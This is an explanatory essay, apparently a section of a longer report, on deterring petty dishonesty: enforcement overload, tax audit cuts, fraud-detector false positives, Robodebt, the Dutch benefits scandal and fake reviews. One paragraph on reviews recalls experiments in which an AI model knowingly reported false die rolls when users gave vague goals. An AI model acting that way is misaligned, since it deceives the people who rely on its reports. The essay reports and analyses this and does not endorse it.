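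The model also assumes that the enforcer can tell which claims are false. If it instead picked 50 of the 1,000 people by lottery, each cheat would face a 5% risk however many others cheated, so no amount of cheating could overload the system. But the expected penalty would be only $5, and all 460 would cheat from the start. The low state exists because investigators follow up leads, such as a tip-off or a receipt that doesn't add up, and overload happens when they have more leads than time. Real agencies use both random checks and leads, and their leads are less reliable than the model assumes.

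Enforcement budgets can grow, as HMRC's has, and in principle any agency could ask for more money when cheating rises. But *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) points out that an agency can't add trained staff at short notice. A tax office might promise to audit every return with deductions above $100,000, and then receive far more of these returns than its inspectors can examine.

Automated checks are harder to overload than human audits. The IRS's Automated Underreporter Program compares tax returns with what employers, banks and others have reported. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, staff closed 987,460 cases from the program in the 2025 fiscal year, about twice the number of audits. A computer can compare twice as many returns at little extra cost, although someone may still have to deal with taxpayers who dispute the results. In the model, an automatic check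 that caught 25% of false claims, however many there were, would keep the expected penalty at $25 or more. That would eliminate the high state if the gain from a false claim were $20. If the gain were $60, the check would have to catch more than 60% of false claims. It would also have to cover the type of claim being made, which matching can't do for cash jobs.

### Lighter penalties for smaller lies

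Becker's approach to crime suggests that a cheap way to deter people is to impose the heaviest possible penalty and spend less on catching offenders. Yet real laws punish minor offences more lightly than serious ones. The usual explanation is that someone who faces the same penalty either way might as well commit the worse offence. Bond and Hagerty showed that the strength of this argument depends on whether enforcement is already overloaded.

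In this model, two people each choose between no crime, a moderate crime and a severe one. The enforcer sees imperfect signs of what each has done and can investigate only one person, so it picks the more suspicious one. This limit gives the model two possible outcomes, a low-crime state and a crime wave, much like the game with Al and Bob. During a crime wave, some reduction in the penalty for moderate crime always does more good than harm, but in the low-crime state a reduction often does more harm.

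Suppose a small exaggeration gains a claimant $11 and a large one $20, after subtracting the effort and guilt of lying, and both carry a $100 penalty. In the high state, where she has a 10% risk of being caught, the small lie is worth $1 on average and the large one $10, so she tells the large one. If the agency cuts the penalty for the small lie to $9, that lie is worth $10.10 and she switches to it. But in the low state, where the agency catches everyone who lies, the same cut tempts an honest claimant to exaggerate, because she gains $11 and pays only $9. The agency therefore needs to know which state it is in before it chooses penalties, and it often won't know, because nobody can count undetected cheats.

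Starting gently also has practical benefits. St. John and colleagues cite the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who recommend persuasion first and harsher sanctions only for people who keep breaking the rules. People are more likely to accept that sequence as fair, whereas a harsh first penalty can lead to bribery or violence.

### Announcing whom to punish first

Kleiman's own remedy needs no extra capacity. Suppose the enforcer in the game with Al and Bob announces that if both men break the rule, it will fine Al. Al is then certain to be fined if he breaks the rule, so he obeys. With Al obeying, Bob is certain to be fined if he breaks it, so he obeys too. Kleiman called this "dynamic concentration". In the car park, a single attendant could start at the front row every day. Drivers would learn to leave those spaces empty, and the attendant would have time to check cars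 further back, until the threat covered the whole car park.

In the population of 1,000, the enforcer could publish a list and promise to punish cheats in that order. Before agents arrive, this would cut the number of cheats from 500 to 40. Those 40 committed people would keep cheating and use up 40 of the 50 available punishments, which would always leave ten for the next person on the list. With 90 committed cheats, the enforcer would run out after punishing 50 of them and have nothing left for anyone further down. If the list was in random order, roughly 250 of the 460 uncommitted cheats would stop. About 300 people would then be cheating instead of 550, with no extra staff.

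The threat has to be believable. If 90% of Kleiman's commuters believed a warning and parked legally, one attendant could ticket all the rest, so the warning might come true even if it began as a bluff. But if the bluff fails, people will be less willing to believe the agency's next threat. The people targeted also need to know that they are targets. This is awkward for a tax office or a shop, because publishing the order of enforcement lets everyone near the bottom know they are safe for now, and an order based on surnames or account numbers would seem unfair to many people.

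Most of the field evidence comes from the policing of more serious offences. Kleiman pointed to HOPE, a Hawaiian programme that promised people on probation a short, certain jail stay for each violation, and to a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point, North Carolina, that involved few arrests. HOPE did well in Hawaii, but a later trial in four other states, published in 2016, found no overall reduction in new arrests. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review, covers programmes like High Point's, in which the authorities warn particular offenders directly. Most evaluations of these programmes found that crime fell, but few assigned people or places to them at random. The programmes also deal with small groups whom the police already know, whereas most people who pad a claim have never been identified.

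There is some evidence that warnings reduce petty dishonesty. Jung and Kim (2021), in *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications*, cite a study by Étienne Blais and Jean-Luc Bacher in which a letter reminding policyholders of the penalties for fraud changed how they behaved. The letters in the Austrian television licence experiment had a similar effect. These results support warning people, which is only half of Kleiman's method. Jung and Kim recommend the whole method for insurance fraud but don't test it, and nobody appears to have tried a published order of punishment on tax returns or refund claims.

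### US tax audits in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, the capacity to punish tax cheats has fallen sharply for reasons unrelated to AI. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) records a 25% cut in the IRS workforce. According to a later TIGTA report, summarised in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025*, the IRS had 27,217 people auditing returns and collecting debts at the end of September 2024, 19,612 a year later and 17,517 by 10 January 2026. Officials in the division for small businesses and the self-employed said they had paused new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September because they didn't know what resources they would have.

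The watchdog says new audits of individuals fell by 30% in the 2025 fiscal year. Taxgirl reports rounded counts by income that suggest a smaller drop of 21%, from about 387,000 to 307,000. Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* cites another internal watchdog, which counted over 120,000 fewer new audits in total. The IRS processed almost 162.8 million individual returns that year, according to WICPA's *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026), so even 307,000 new audits would be about one for every 530 returns.

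Audit rates vary widely around the average. The IRS audited 6.6% of the 2021 returns that reported an income of $10 million or more, but only 0.9% of those between $1 million and $5 million. The Senate Finance Committee's *Letter to Acting Commissioner Bessent on audit fairness* complained that the rate was 0.7% for people claiming the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages, and 0.02% for partnerships. Petty cheating on a credit is therefore riskier than much larger cheating through a partnership. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* explains that checking a tax credit takes little work, because the IRS can usually do it by post and look at only one or two questions.

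The IRS's leaders argue that enforcement is holding up. Its chief executive told senators in April 2026 that enforcement revenue was up 12% for the year (Slowey, 2026, *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts*). The figure covers the first five months of the fiscal year, according to Reuters, and the IRS collected about $2 billion from its five largest cases. In the previous full year, enforcement revenue fell by only 5%, to $93.8 billion, and was still higher than in 2023.

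These totals are a poor measure of the risk of being caught hiding income. In the 2025 fiscal year, 87% of enforcement revenue came from collecting tax that the IRS already knew people owed. Automatic letters, which the agency had suspended during the pandemic and restarted in 2024, helped bring in that money. Revenue from audits rose from $7.1 billion to $10 billion as the agency hired staff, then fell to $6.5 billion after the cuts. Audits can take years, so money arriving in 2026 partly comes from work that began before the staff left. Slowey also reports that the IRS expects to begin 2,264 audits of high-income individuals in the 2026 fiscal year, down from 6,786 the year before.

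Better targeting might make up for some of the lost audits. Bisignano (2026) told the Senate in *Written testimony of the Honorable Frank J. Bisignano* that AI and data analysis now catch evasion the agency would have missed a few years ago, and will reduce the time auditors waste on honest taxpayers. If each audit were 40% more likely to find a cheat, 30% fewer audits would catch nearly as many cheats. But his testimony gives no figures for the improvement. Spending on enforcement is also due to fall from $7.2 billion to about $5.1 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, and Reuters reports plans to cut roughly another 5,000 enforcement staff.

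The cuts hardly change the incentive for the decorator with $600 in undeclared cash. At a 25% tax rate, he saves $150 by not declaring it. If an audit would cost him $300 and he has an average chance of one, the fall from 387,000 audits to 307,000 lowers his expected penalty from about 72 cents to 57 cents, so audits weren't deterring him much even before the cuts. About 65% of sole proprietors were found to have underreported, so cash income may already be close to the high-cheating state. Overload is a bigger danger where cheats still run a serious risk, as in a university department that has time to investigate every suspicious essay but wouldn't if there were five times as many.

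### Insurance fraud in South Korea

South Korea's insurance regulator, the Financial Supervisory Service, deals with many more small cases. Jung and Kim report that the authorities caught 98,826 people for insurance fraud in 2020, 25% more than two years earlier. About 56% of the cases involved less than 3 million won (roughly $2,500 at the time). Nearly three-quarters of the people caught had made false or exaggerated claims, and only about a tenth had staged an accident or caused damage on purpose. The totals include organised groups, so petty dishonesty accounts for only part of them.

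The police arrested 3,330 people under the country's special insurance fraud law that year, equal to 3.4% of those caught. That figure leaves out most insurance fraud cases, which go through the courts under the general fraud law and which police statistics don't count separately, so it doesn't by itself show severe overload. Jung and Kim nevertheless say that investigators, who also have violent crime and larger frauds to deal with, give these cases low priority because each one is small.

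It is harder to tell whether detection is falling behind. The authorities detected fraud worth 1.53% of insurance claims, a share that had been declining for some time. Jung and Kim think the authorities are missing more fraud, since the number of people caught kept rising. But investigators may instead have been finding more small cases, and the figures don't distinguish this from a rise in cheating. An agency that counts only the people it catches could pass the tipping point without noticing, because its staff would be just as busy in the high state as in the low one.

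## When detecting a false claim is worth the cost

South Korean investigators give small insurance frauds low priority, which often makes financial sense because investigating a small claim can cost more than the claim is worth. AI might make checks cheap enough to change this, but it can also make accusations cheaper, including false ones. The governments of Australia and the Netherlands have both paid large sums to people they wrongly pursued in mass checks.

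### A million small claims

Suppose an online marketplace receives a million refund claims a year, each for $60, and 2% of them are false (the base rate). Its detector catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones (the false positives).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest claims | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |

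About 35% of the flagged claims are honest, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest claims, because honest claims outnumber false ones 49 to 1. If only 0.2% of claims were false, the same detector would flag 1,800 false claims and 9,980 honest ones, so 85% of its flags would be wrong. AI-text detectors have the same problem in universities where few students cheat.

The marketplace therefore has to investigate before it accuses anyone. At $200 per investigation, checking all 27,800 flagged claims costs $5.56 million. Investigators who made no mistakes and got all the money back would recover $1.08 million. Recovery alone would cover the expense only if each check cost less than about $39, which is $1.08 million divided by 27,800. Even a detector that never flagged an honest claim would raise that limit only to $60.

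Even if the checks deterred every false claim, they would still cost more than they saved. The marketplace would save the $1.2 million that false claims now cost it, but it would spend $1.96 million a year investigating 9,800 honest claims.

This assumes that the number of false claims would stay at 20,000 without checks. If people learned that nobody was checking and the number rose to 100,000, checks that prevented the rise would be worth up to $6 million a year. The marketplace might then sensibly run some checks at a loss. It could also investigate only a fraction of the flagged claims and close the accounts of the cheats it catches, which would cost less and still deter some people.

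### Whether checking gets cheaper as fast as claiming

The $39 limit is the value of a claim multiplied by the share of flags that are correct. It doesn't depend on how many claims arrive. If AI agents doubled the numbers of honest and false claims, the marketplace's costs and recoveries would both double.

AI could help the marketplace by reducing the cost of an investigation. At $20 each, the checks would cost $556,000 and leave a surplus of $524,000. But agents also make smaller false claims worthwhile, since few people would spend half an hour on a false claim for $6, but people might let an agent file one for a few cents. For claims of that size, a check would have to cost less than about $3.90 to be worthwhile. Agents might also write false claims that look more like honest ones. If the detector caught only half of the false $60 claims, the most a check could cost and still be worthwhile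 would fall from $39 to about $30.

These sums leave out honest customers' time. If each of the 9,800 spends an hour finding photographs and answering questions, and values that hour at $15, they lose another $147,000. That time and the cost of the investigations are both net losses.

### What tax audits earn

Audits of the highest earners can bring in several times what they cost. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) combines IRS records of the revenue from each audit with the agency's accounts of staff time and overheads. It covers in-person audits of individuals, not the simpler ones done by post. For returns filed from 2010 to 2014, each dollar spent on audits initially brought in an average of $2.17. Audits of people in the bottom half of the income distribution brought in only 96 cents per dollar, while audits of the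 top 0.1% brought in $6.29.

The researchers studied audits that the IRS had assigned at random and found that people paid more tax for at least 14 years afterward. In present value, the extra tax was worth 3.2 times what the audit itself had raised. They also estimated that an additional audit costs less than an average one, because some overheads are fixed. From these results, they concluded that an extra dollar spent on audits yields about $5 from the bottom half of taxpayers by income and more than $12 from the top tenth. These figures count only tax from the people audited, so the return would be higher if audits also made other taxpayers more honest.

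These results don't justify an IRS audit of the decorator over his $600 cash job. An in-person audit of someone in the bottom half of the income distribution cost an average of $5,218. If he hides $150 in tax every year and the audit finds nothing else, recovering that year's tax and keeping him honest for the next 14 years would bring in only $2,250. Audits in that income group pay for themselves because on average they find much more than this.

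AI may also reduce the cost of an audit by less than it first appears. In the bottom half, the auditor's wages for time spent directly on the case came to $1,020, about a fifth of the total. The rest went on management, staff benefits, buildings and other overheads. Free software that did all of the auditor's direct work would therefore cut the total by about a fifth, unless the agency also reduced these other costs.

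Deterrence can matter even more when the same organisation files claims repeatedly. In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2024) studied hospital audits by Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and found that each dollar spent on monitoring saved the government $24–29. About 90% of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped providing, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, and Shi found no evidence that patients' health suffered. But the audits looked for unnecessary treatment, which usually doesn't involve lying. Hospitals also submit enough claims to learn how auditors treat them and change their procedures, while someone who makes one false refund claim a year may never learn that the shop has started checking.

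### What benefit reviews earn

Britain's benefit reviews deal with something closer to petty dishonesty. Since 2022, human agents working for the Department for Work and Pensions have been reviewing existing Universal Credit claims by asking claimants for evidence and interviewing them by phone. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts the cost of the first 1.15 million reviews at about £358 million, or roughly £311 each. Each agent completes about one review a day.

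DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that 21% of these claims were incorrect, including honest mistakes and underpayments. The reviews therefore cost about £1,470 for each incorrect claim they found. DWP estimates that they saved £1,168 million, a little over £3 for each pound spent. About half of that, £581 million, had reached the public accounts by March 2025. The rest is what DWP expects it would otherwise have overpaid later, which depends on how long it assumes each error would have lasted.

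A £311 review can be worthwhile because an error in a monthly benefit, unlike a false refund, repeats until somebody corrects it. But returns may shrink as the reviews expand. The share of reviewed claims that were incorrect fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in 2024–25, possibly because agents had started with the most suspicious cases. Universal Credit overpayments have since fallen from 9.7% to 8.5% of spending, mostly because fraud over earnings declined, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The reviews probably contributed, though DWP was also tightening other controls.

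Most overpayments are still never recorded as anyone's debt. In 2024–25, DWP recorded £1.35 billion in new overpayments to about a million Universal Credit claimants, compared with an estimated £6.35 billion overpaid. Even when it identifies a debt, it doesn't pursue the money if recovery would cost too much or cause hardship.

### AI in fraud detection

DWP also uses machine learning to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable loans to people waiting for their first payment. The model, trained on past cases, scores each new request for risk. High-scoring requests go to an official, who decides whether to pay without being told that the model picked them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the requests the model selected were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as a random sample.

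How often the model's selections are wrong depends on the share of requests that are fraudulent, so that ratio alone can't show it. The selections would be right 58% of the time if 20% of requests were fraudulent, but less than 3% of the time if 1% were. DWP estimates that fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances in 2024–25. If the share of fraudulent requests was at the top of that range, 7.5%, about 22% of the selections would be right and the rest would be genuine requests.

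The mistakes also affect some groups more than others. The model selected people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but officials who checked the older group's cases were only 58% as likely to confirm fraud. It selected foreign nationals at 2.3 times the rate for British ones, and officials confirmed fraud about equally often in both groups. This suggests that there was some basis for selecting foreigners more often, but it also means that genuine requests from foreigners were more than twice as likely to be held up. After seeing confidential data, IMA (2026), the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, was satisfied that the model doesn't use nationality as a risk factor, though other details that vary with nationality could still produce the gap. DWP said it would retrain the model.

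DWP's model has saved little money so far. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that over three years officials rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had selected, saving less than £5 million. DWP doesn't know what the model cost. Its most senior official told MPs that other improvements to controls had prevented far more fraud. The model also doesn't address the largest losses, which come from undeclared earnings, partners and savings. Models for those were still in development in October 2025.

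Larger figures exist, but they don't isolate the effect of AI. GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026) reports that the US Treasury says it saved over $4 billion in fraud and other improper payments in one year through better controls, including data analysis. GAO also cites a British review which found that preventing fraud returned about four times as much as pursuing it afterwards. In its assessment of Britain's new fraud legislation, DWP similarly expected a net benefit of £2 billion over ten years from using bank data to check eligibility, but a net cost of £124.5 million from the new powers to recover overpayments and enforce penalties.

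### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made it very cheap for the government to accuse people of having been overpaid benefits. It compared the income that recipients had reported every fortnight with their annual income in tax records. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), the system generally spread the income an employer had declared evenly over the fortnights it covered. If that average was more than a recipient could earn in a fortnight without losing benefits, the government presumed it had overpaid them and raised a debt.

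Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while she is claiming. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The method works only for people with steady earnings, but people who move in and out of work are the ones likely to need benefits for part of a year.

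Under Robodebt, the Australian government sent debt notices without a human check, and more than A$1.7 billion of the debts were wrong, according to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*. Hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money they didn't owe. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was unlawful and had contributed to several suicides. In a first settlement in 2020, the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's timeline. RNZ (2025) reports that the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million, bringing total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. Ministers had promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion, according to The Independent.

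### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

When the Dutch tax office investigated a childcare organisation, it stopped paying childcare benefit to every parent registered there before checking whether any of them had done anything wrong. Herstel Toeslagen, the government's compensation service, acknowledges that officials then lost or mishandled the evidence parents sent in, and that parents who objected waited a very long time for a reply.

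The penalties made these errors far worse. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office ordered parents to repay all the childcare benefit they had ever received, sometimes over a tiny mistake, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud. Some lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

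In December 2020 the government decided to pay affected parents €30,000 each without first working out what each had lost, and 44,000 people eventually received compensation. At least 20,000 of them may not have been victims, according to sources cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). They qualified because the tax office had supposedly stopped their benefit without sending a letter inviting them to respond, but its records indicated that many had received one. The finance ministry didn't explicitly deny the figure, but said nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, the mistaken payments come to at least €600 million. The parents weren't necessarily dishonest, since some may have forgotten a letter from years earlier. Officials had decided to believe parents because the state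 had wrongly refused to before, which made mistaken payments more likely.

### Bad detection or too much of it

Better detection would have prevented most of the false debts in Australia. Averaging was the wrong test for anyone with irregular earnings, and fortnightly pay records would have shown that the woman in the example owed nothing. The head of the royal commission called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology", in a preface that the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. But she was more startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

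The argument is much weaker for the Netherlands. The tax office stopped parents' payments before checking their individual claims. A perfect detector would also have flagged parents who had made a small mistake, and the rules would still have required them to repay everything.

Many people suffered because of the scale, but scale doesn't explain the errors. DWP's agents reviewed more than a million claims in three years, and a person examined the evidence before correcting anyone's benefit. Those reviews have drawn complaints too, because they demand a lot of paperwork and DWP can suspend payments to people who miss a two-week deadline. Still, a large programme can include checks that reveal when a suspicion is wrong.

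The more basic fault in both countries was to treat a suspicion as a finding. Automation makes this tempting. If the marketplace in the example dropped its $200 investigations and refused all 27,800 flagged claims, it would spend almost nothing and keep about $1.67 million, including $588,000 that belongs to honest customers. Few of them would fight over $60, so the marketplace would record nearly all of that money as fraud prevented. The investigations had limited how many people it could afford to accuse and had shown it when it was wrong. Without them, it would have little reason to look for a better detector, even though one would reduce the number of honest people it cheats.

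The acceptable number of wrong refusals depends partly on values. In *What Does the Public Actually Think About the Access-Fraud Tradeoff?*, Moynihan reports that he and his colleagues asked 2,250 Americans how many ineligible people they would let onto a benefit programme so that 1,000 more eligible people could get help. The average answer was about 192. He presents this as tolerance of some fraud, but by that ratio people would accept only about 1,900 false claims to spare the marketplace's 9,800 honest customers, far fewer than the 18,000 that automatic refusal stops. Many respondents might therefore put up with automatic refusals. However, the survey asked about access to benefits, not accusations or debts. The harm from a mistake also varies widely, from a Universal Credit advance that typically arrives a day late to the possible loss of a Dutch parent's home.

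## Fake reviews, refund claims and expense receipts

Shops, restaurants and employers often decide small claims based on a photograph, a receipt or a few sentences, and AI can now produce all three. If agents make petty dishonesty more common, businesses should be among the first to notice. But the best studies of fake reviews use data from before ChatGPT's release, and the evidence on refunds and receipts comes mostly from individual cases and from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

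### How sellers buy reviews

Sellers pay for many fake reviews. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers offered to refund customers who left five-star reviews. In 2020 they found about 23 such groups on an average day, with about 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to several. Most reviewers got only a free product, but about 15% of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. A shopper who misleads strangers for a free product is committing petty dishonesty, though the seller may be a professional cheat.

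The researchers followed about 1,500 of these products. Once a seller began recruiting, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5, and sales from about 16 units a week to 20. The ratings slipped back within a month, and sales fell after the seller stopped buying reviews.

Those figures can't show that the reviews caused the extra sales, because many sellers also cut prices and advertised more. A purge by Amazon in March 2020 helped to isolate the effect. The company deleted far more reviews than usual, and 74 sellers in the sample happened to start recruiting reviewers around that time, so their products gained few reviews. The researchers compared these products with similar ones whose sellers had recruited at other times. Amazon ranks products by sales, with the bestseller at number 1. The affected products ended up with rank numbers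 about 45% higher, meaning lower sales, than if they had fared like the others. The estimate is imprecise because so few products were affected (the data fit anything from about 16% to 83%), but it is good evidence that fake reviews increase sales.

After the campaigns of bought reviews ended, the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days, it passed 20% within two months. Some angry shoppers may have been trying to correct an inflated rating, but the text of their reviews suggests that many had bought something bad. Words such as "broke" and "return" distinguished the later one-star reviews from those the same products had received before the campaigns. Some economists have argued that bought reviews may be harmless, because a seller could use them to advertise a good product that nobody has heard of, which would then earn honest praise from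 the people who try it. If that were the usual pattern, ratings would have held up after the campaigns ended.

### What false ratings cost shoppers

In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues had 10,000 people in Britain shop on an imitation of Amazon. Each person chose one of five equally priced products of the same type (headphones, dash-cams or vacuum cleaners) and had a chance of receiving it free. Which?, a consumer group that tests products, had labelled the worst of the five a "Don't Buy". With honest reviews, about one person in ten chose it. Inflating its star rating raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding fake written reviews raised it by about six more, to over a fifth.

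To estimate what these mistakes cost, the researchers asked another 1,000 people what they would pay for each product if they knew how good it was. By that measure, the fake stars and text together cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar spent. A general warning about fake reviews, with tips on spotting them, reduced the harm by 44%. Which? paid for the study and sells its own product ratings, so it has an interest in the result, though random assignment makes such a result hard to bias.

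A model of the real Amazon market gives a much smaller figure. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) used data on about 1,500 products whose sellers had bought reviews, and on their close competitors, to estimate what would happen if all the fake reviews vanished. It estimated that fake reviews cost consumers about 24 cents, or 1% of the median price. They let the median cheating seller charge 23 cents more, while the median honest seller charged 6 cents less to compete. In a 2025 version, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, cheating sellers' unit sales were 27.2% higher on average and honest sellers' were 4.4% lower.

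Differences between the two settings help explain the gap between 12% and 1%. In the experiment, the fake praise always went to the worst of the five products, and prices were fixed. On Amazon, the products that bought reviews had slightly better ratings than comparable ones, and honest sellers could respond by cutting prices. The 1% figure is probably closer to the average loss, and the 12% figure to the loss when fake reviews promote a very bad product.

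Gandhi and colleagues also separated the harm of being misled from the harm of general mistrust. Shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were, but were bad at telling which products used them. Mistrust led them to pass over some good products. It also made high ratings less informative, which forced sellers of good products to compete on price, and shoppers' savings roughly offset the harm from mistrust. Most of the loss therefore came from people being misled into buying worse products, and the market was far from the collapse in Akerlof's used-car model. This finding doesn't guarantee that the market would survive many more fake reviews. Their model leaves out honest newcomers, who might never enter a market where good ratings mean little.

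Nobody would notice losing 24 cents on a purchase, but over a billion purchases the losses would total $240 million. Part of that would be a transfer to sellers through higher prices, and the rest would be a net loss.

### What AI changes about reviews

The main cost in the trade in fake Amazon reviews was the product the seller gave away. AI makes the text of a review almost free, but a seller who wants a review from somebody who has bought the product still has to pay for the purchase. Agents therefore do reduce effort here, but that doesn't matter much.

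Better prose may not make fake reviews much more convincing, because shoppers already seem to fall for badly written ones. Akesson and colleagues found that deliberately sloppy fakes, including some whose writers mentioned being paid, affected purchases about as much as more careful ones. In the Amazon research, reading the reviews didn't help people identify the products whose sellers had bought reviews.

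Easily generated text matters more on sites where anyone can post without buying anything. Someone who praises a café in return for a free dinner has to make up details about a meal he never ate, and an agent can do that for him. Delegating the review may also make him feel less guilty, because a request like "Help my friend's café with a nice review" is about as vague as the goal dial that most participants in the dice experiments used to cheat. The agent is also unlikely to refuse. In those experiments, the model had the true die roll and could tell that it was reporting a false one. A model drafting a review usually can't tell whether the user has eaten at the café, so even one that refuses clearly dishonest requests would help.

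Customers also write false reviews that no seller has paid for, perhaps to help a friend or to punish a shop that refused a refund. The Amazon studies provide almost no evidence on these, because the researchers found products through sellers' requests for reviews. Easy delegation to AI agents could add the most new cheating among these unpaid reviews.

Counting AI-written reviews wouldn't show how much AI has added to the number of fake ones. Even without false positives, the count would include reviews by real customers who wanted help with their spelling, and it would miss every fake that a person wrote by hand. Fakes were also common before ChatGPT was released in 2022. Akesson and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that classed around 42% of 720 million Amazon reviews as fake or unreliable, so a similar figure today wouldn't be evidence that AI had changed anything.

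Amazon was reasonably good at finding bought reviews but slow to delete them. Sherry He and colleagues found that it eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers had recruited reviewers. Deletion took more than 100 days on average, though half of the deletions came within 53 days. The average recruiting campaign lasted only 23 days, so the seller had usually made the extra sales by the time the fake reviews disappeared. The researchers saw few signs that Amazon banned sellers or moved their products down its search results. Because sellers already faced so little deterrence, a surge of AI-written reviews could hardly weaken it much.

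One reason may be that a platform doesn't bear all the harm from fake reviews. In a 2024 draft of *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi and colleagues estimated that Amazon would lose a little revenue if fake reviews and the mistrust they cause disappeared. In the later version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) concluded that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but still found limits to its incentive to police them. A platform has especially little to gain from removing fakes quietly, because it loses the inflated sales without gaining shoppers' trust.

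### The law and the Rytr case

In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, banned the sale and purchase of fake consumer reviews, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation. Even at a 1% chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is about $520 per review, far more than most of the products sellers give away are worth. But the rule is aimed at businesses, so a customer who invents a review for his own reasons is unlikely to be penalized under it.

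In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The older system was slow. In May 2020 the authority announced an investigation into misleading reviews, but Google and Amazon did not promise tougher measures until 2025.

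These laws deal with people who post or pay for fake reviews, but the FTC also tried to act against a company that made them easier to write. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a setting for testimonials and reviews. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC alleged that the tool could turn minimal input into unlimited detailed, genuine-sounding reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. It argued that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people post fakes. Rytr hadn't posted any reviews itself and settled without admitting liability, as JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* explains. The settlement banned it for 20 years from selling any service that generates reviews or testimonials, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final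 Order*.

The ban lasted about a year, from the FTC's final order on 18 December 2024 until the agency set it aside on 22 December 2025, according to the timeline in TINA.org's *Rytr*. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the agency cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which tells federal agencies to roll back decisions that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC also said its original complaint had failed to show a violation of the law. Andrew Ferguson, who was chairman by the time of the reversal, had dissented from the original action. He had argued that the tool had lawful as well as unlawful uses, and that nobody had alleged Rytr knew of any deception.

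Ferguson was right that lawful uses exist. A woman who has eaten at a café can type "good soup, slow service" and ask for a paragraph. But a subscriber who generates tens of thousands of reviews can't have tried that many products, and according to the complaint, Rytr set no limit on the number. A cap might have stopped the heaviest users without inconveniencing honest reviewers like her. The order made little difference to petty dishonesty, since anyone who wanted one false review could get it from a general-purpose chatbot.

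### Pictures of damage that never happened

A Chinese buyer used AI-generated footage to claim a refund on an order of six crabs. Commenters on a post by the security writer Schneier (2025) noted that one crab had the wrong number of legs, and that two videos showed different numbers of males and females. They reported that the fraud involved 195 yuan, or about $27, and that the buyer spent eight days in detention. If the buyer would have paid $100 to avoid each day, the total penalty, including repayment, was equivalent to about $827. The expected penalty would then have exceeded the refund if the chance of punishment was above roughly 3%.

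The real chance is probably lower for most people who try this. China Daily (2025) describes a small family business that lost an order worth less than 1,000 yuan ($142) to a similar claim. The shopping platform said it couldn't determine whether the pictures were AI-generated, and the sum was too small for a fraud case. A buyer sent another seller a picture of a dirty, worn plush toy worth 50 yuan and asked for a refund without returning it. An AI detection tool found signs that the picture was fake. According to Lu's *China consumers use AI to alter product photos, claim refunds*, several online sellers reported similar claims around the Double 11 shopping festival.

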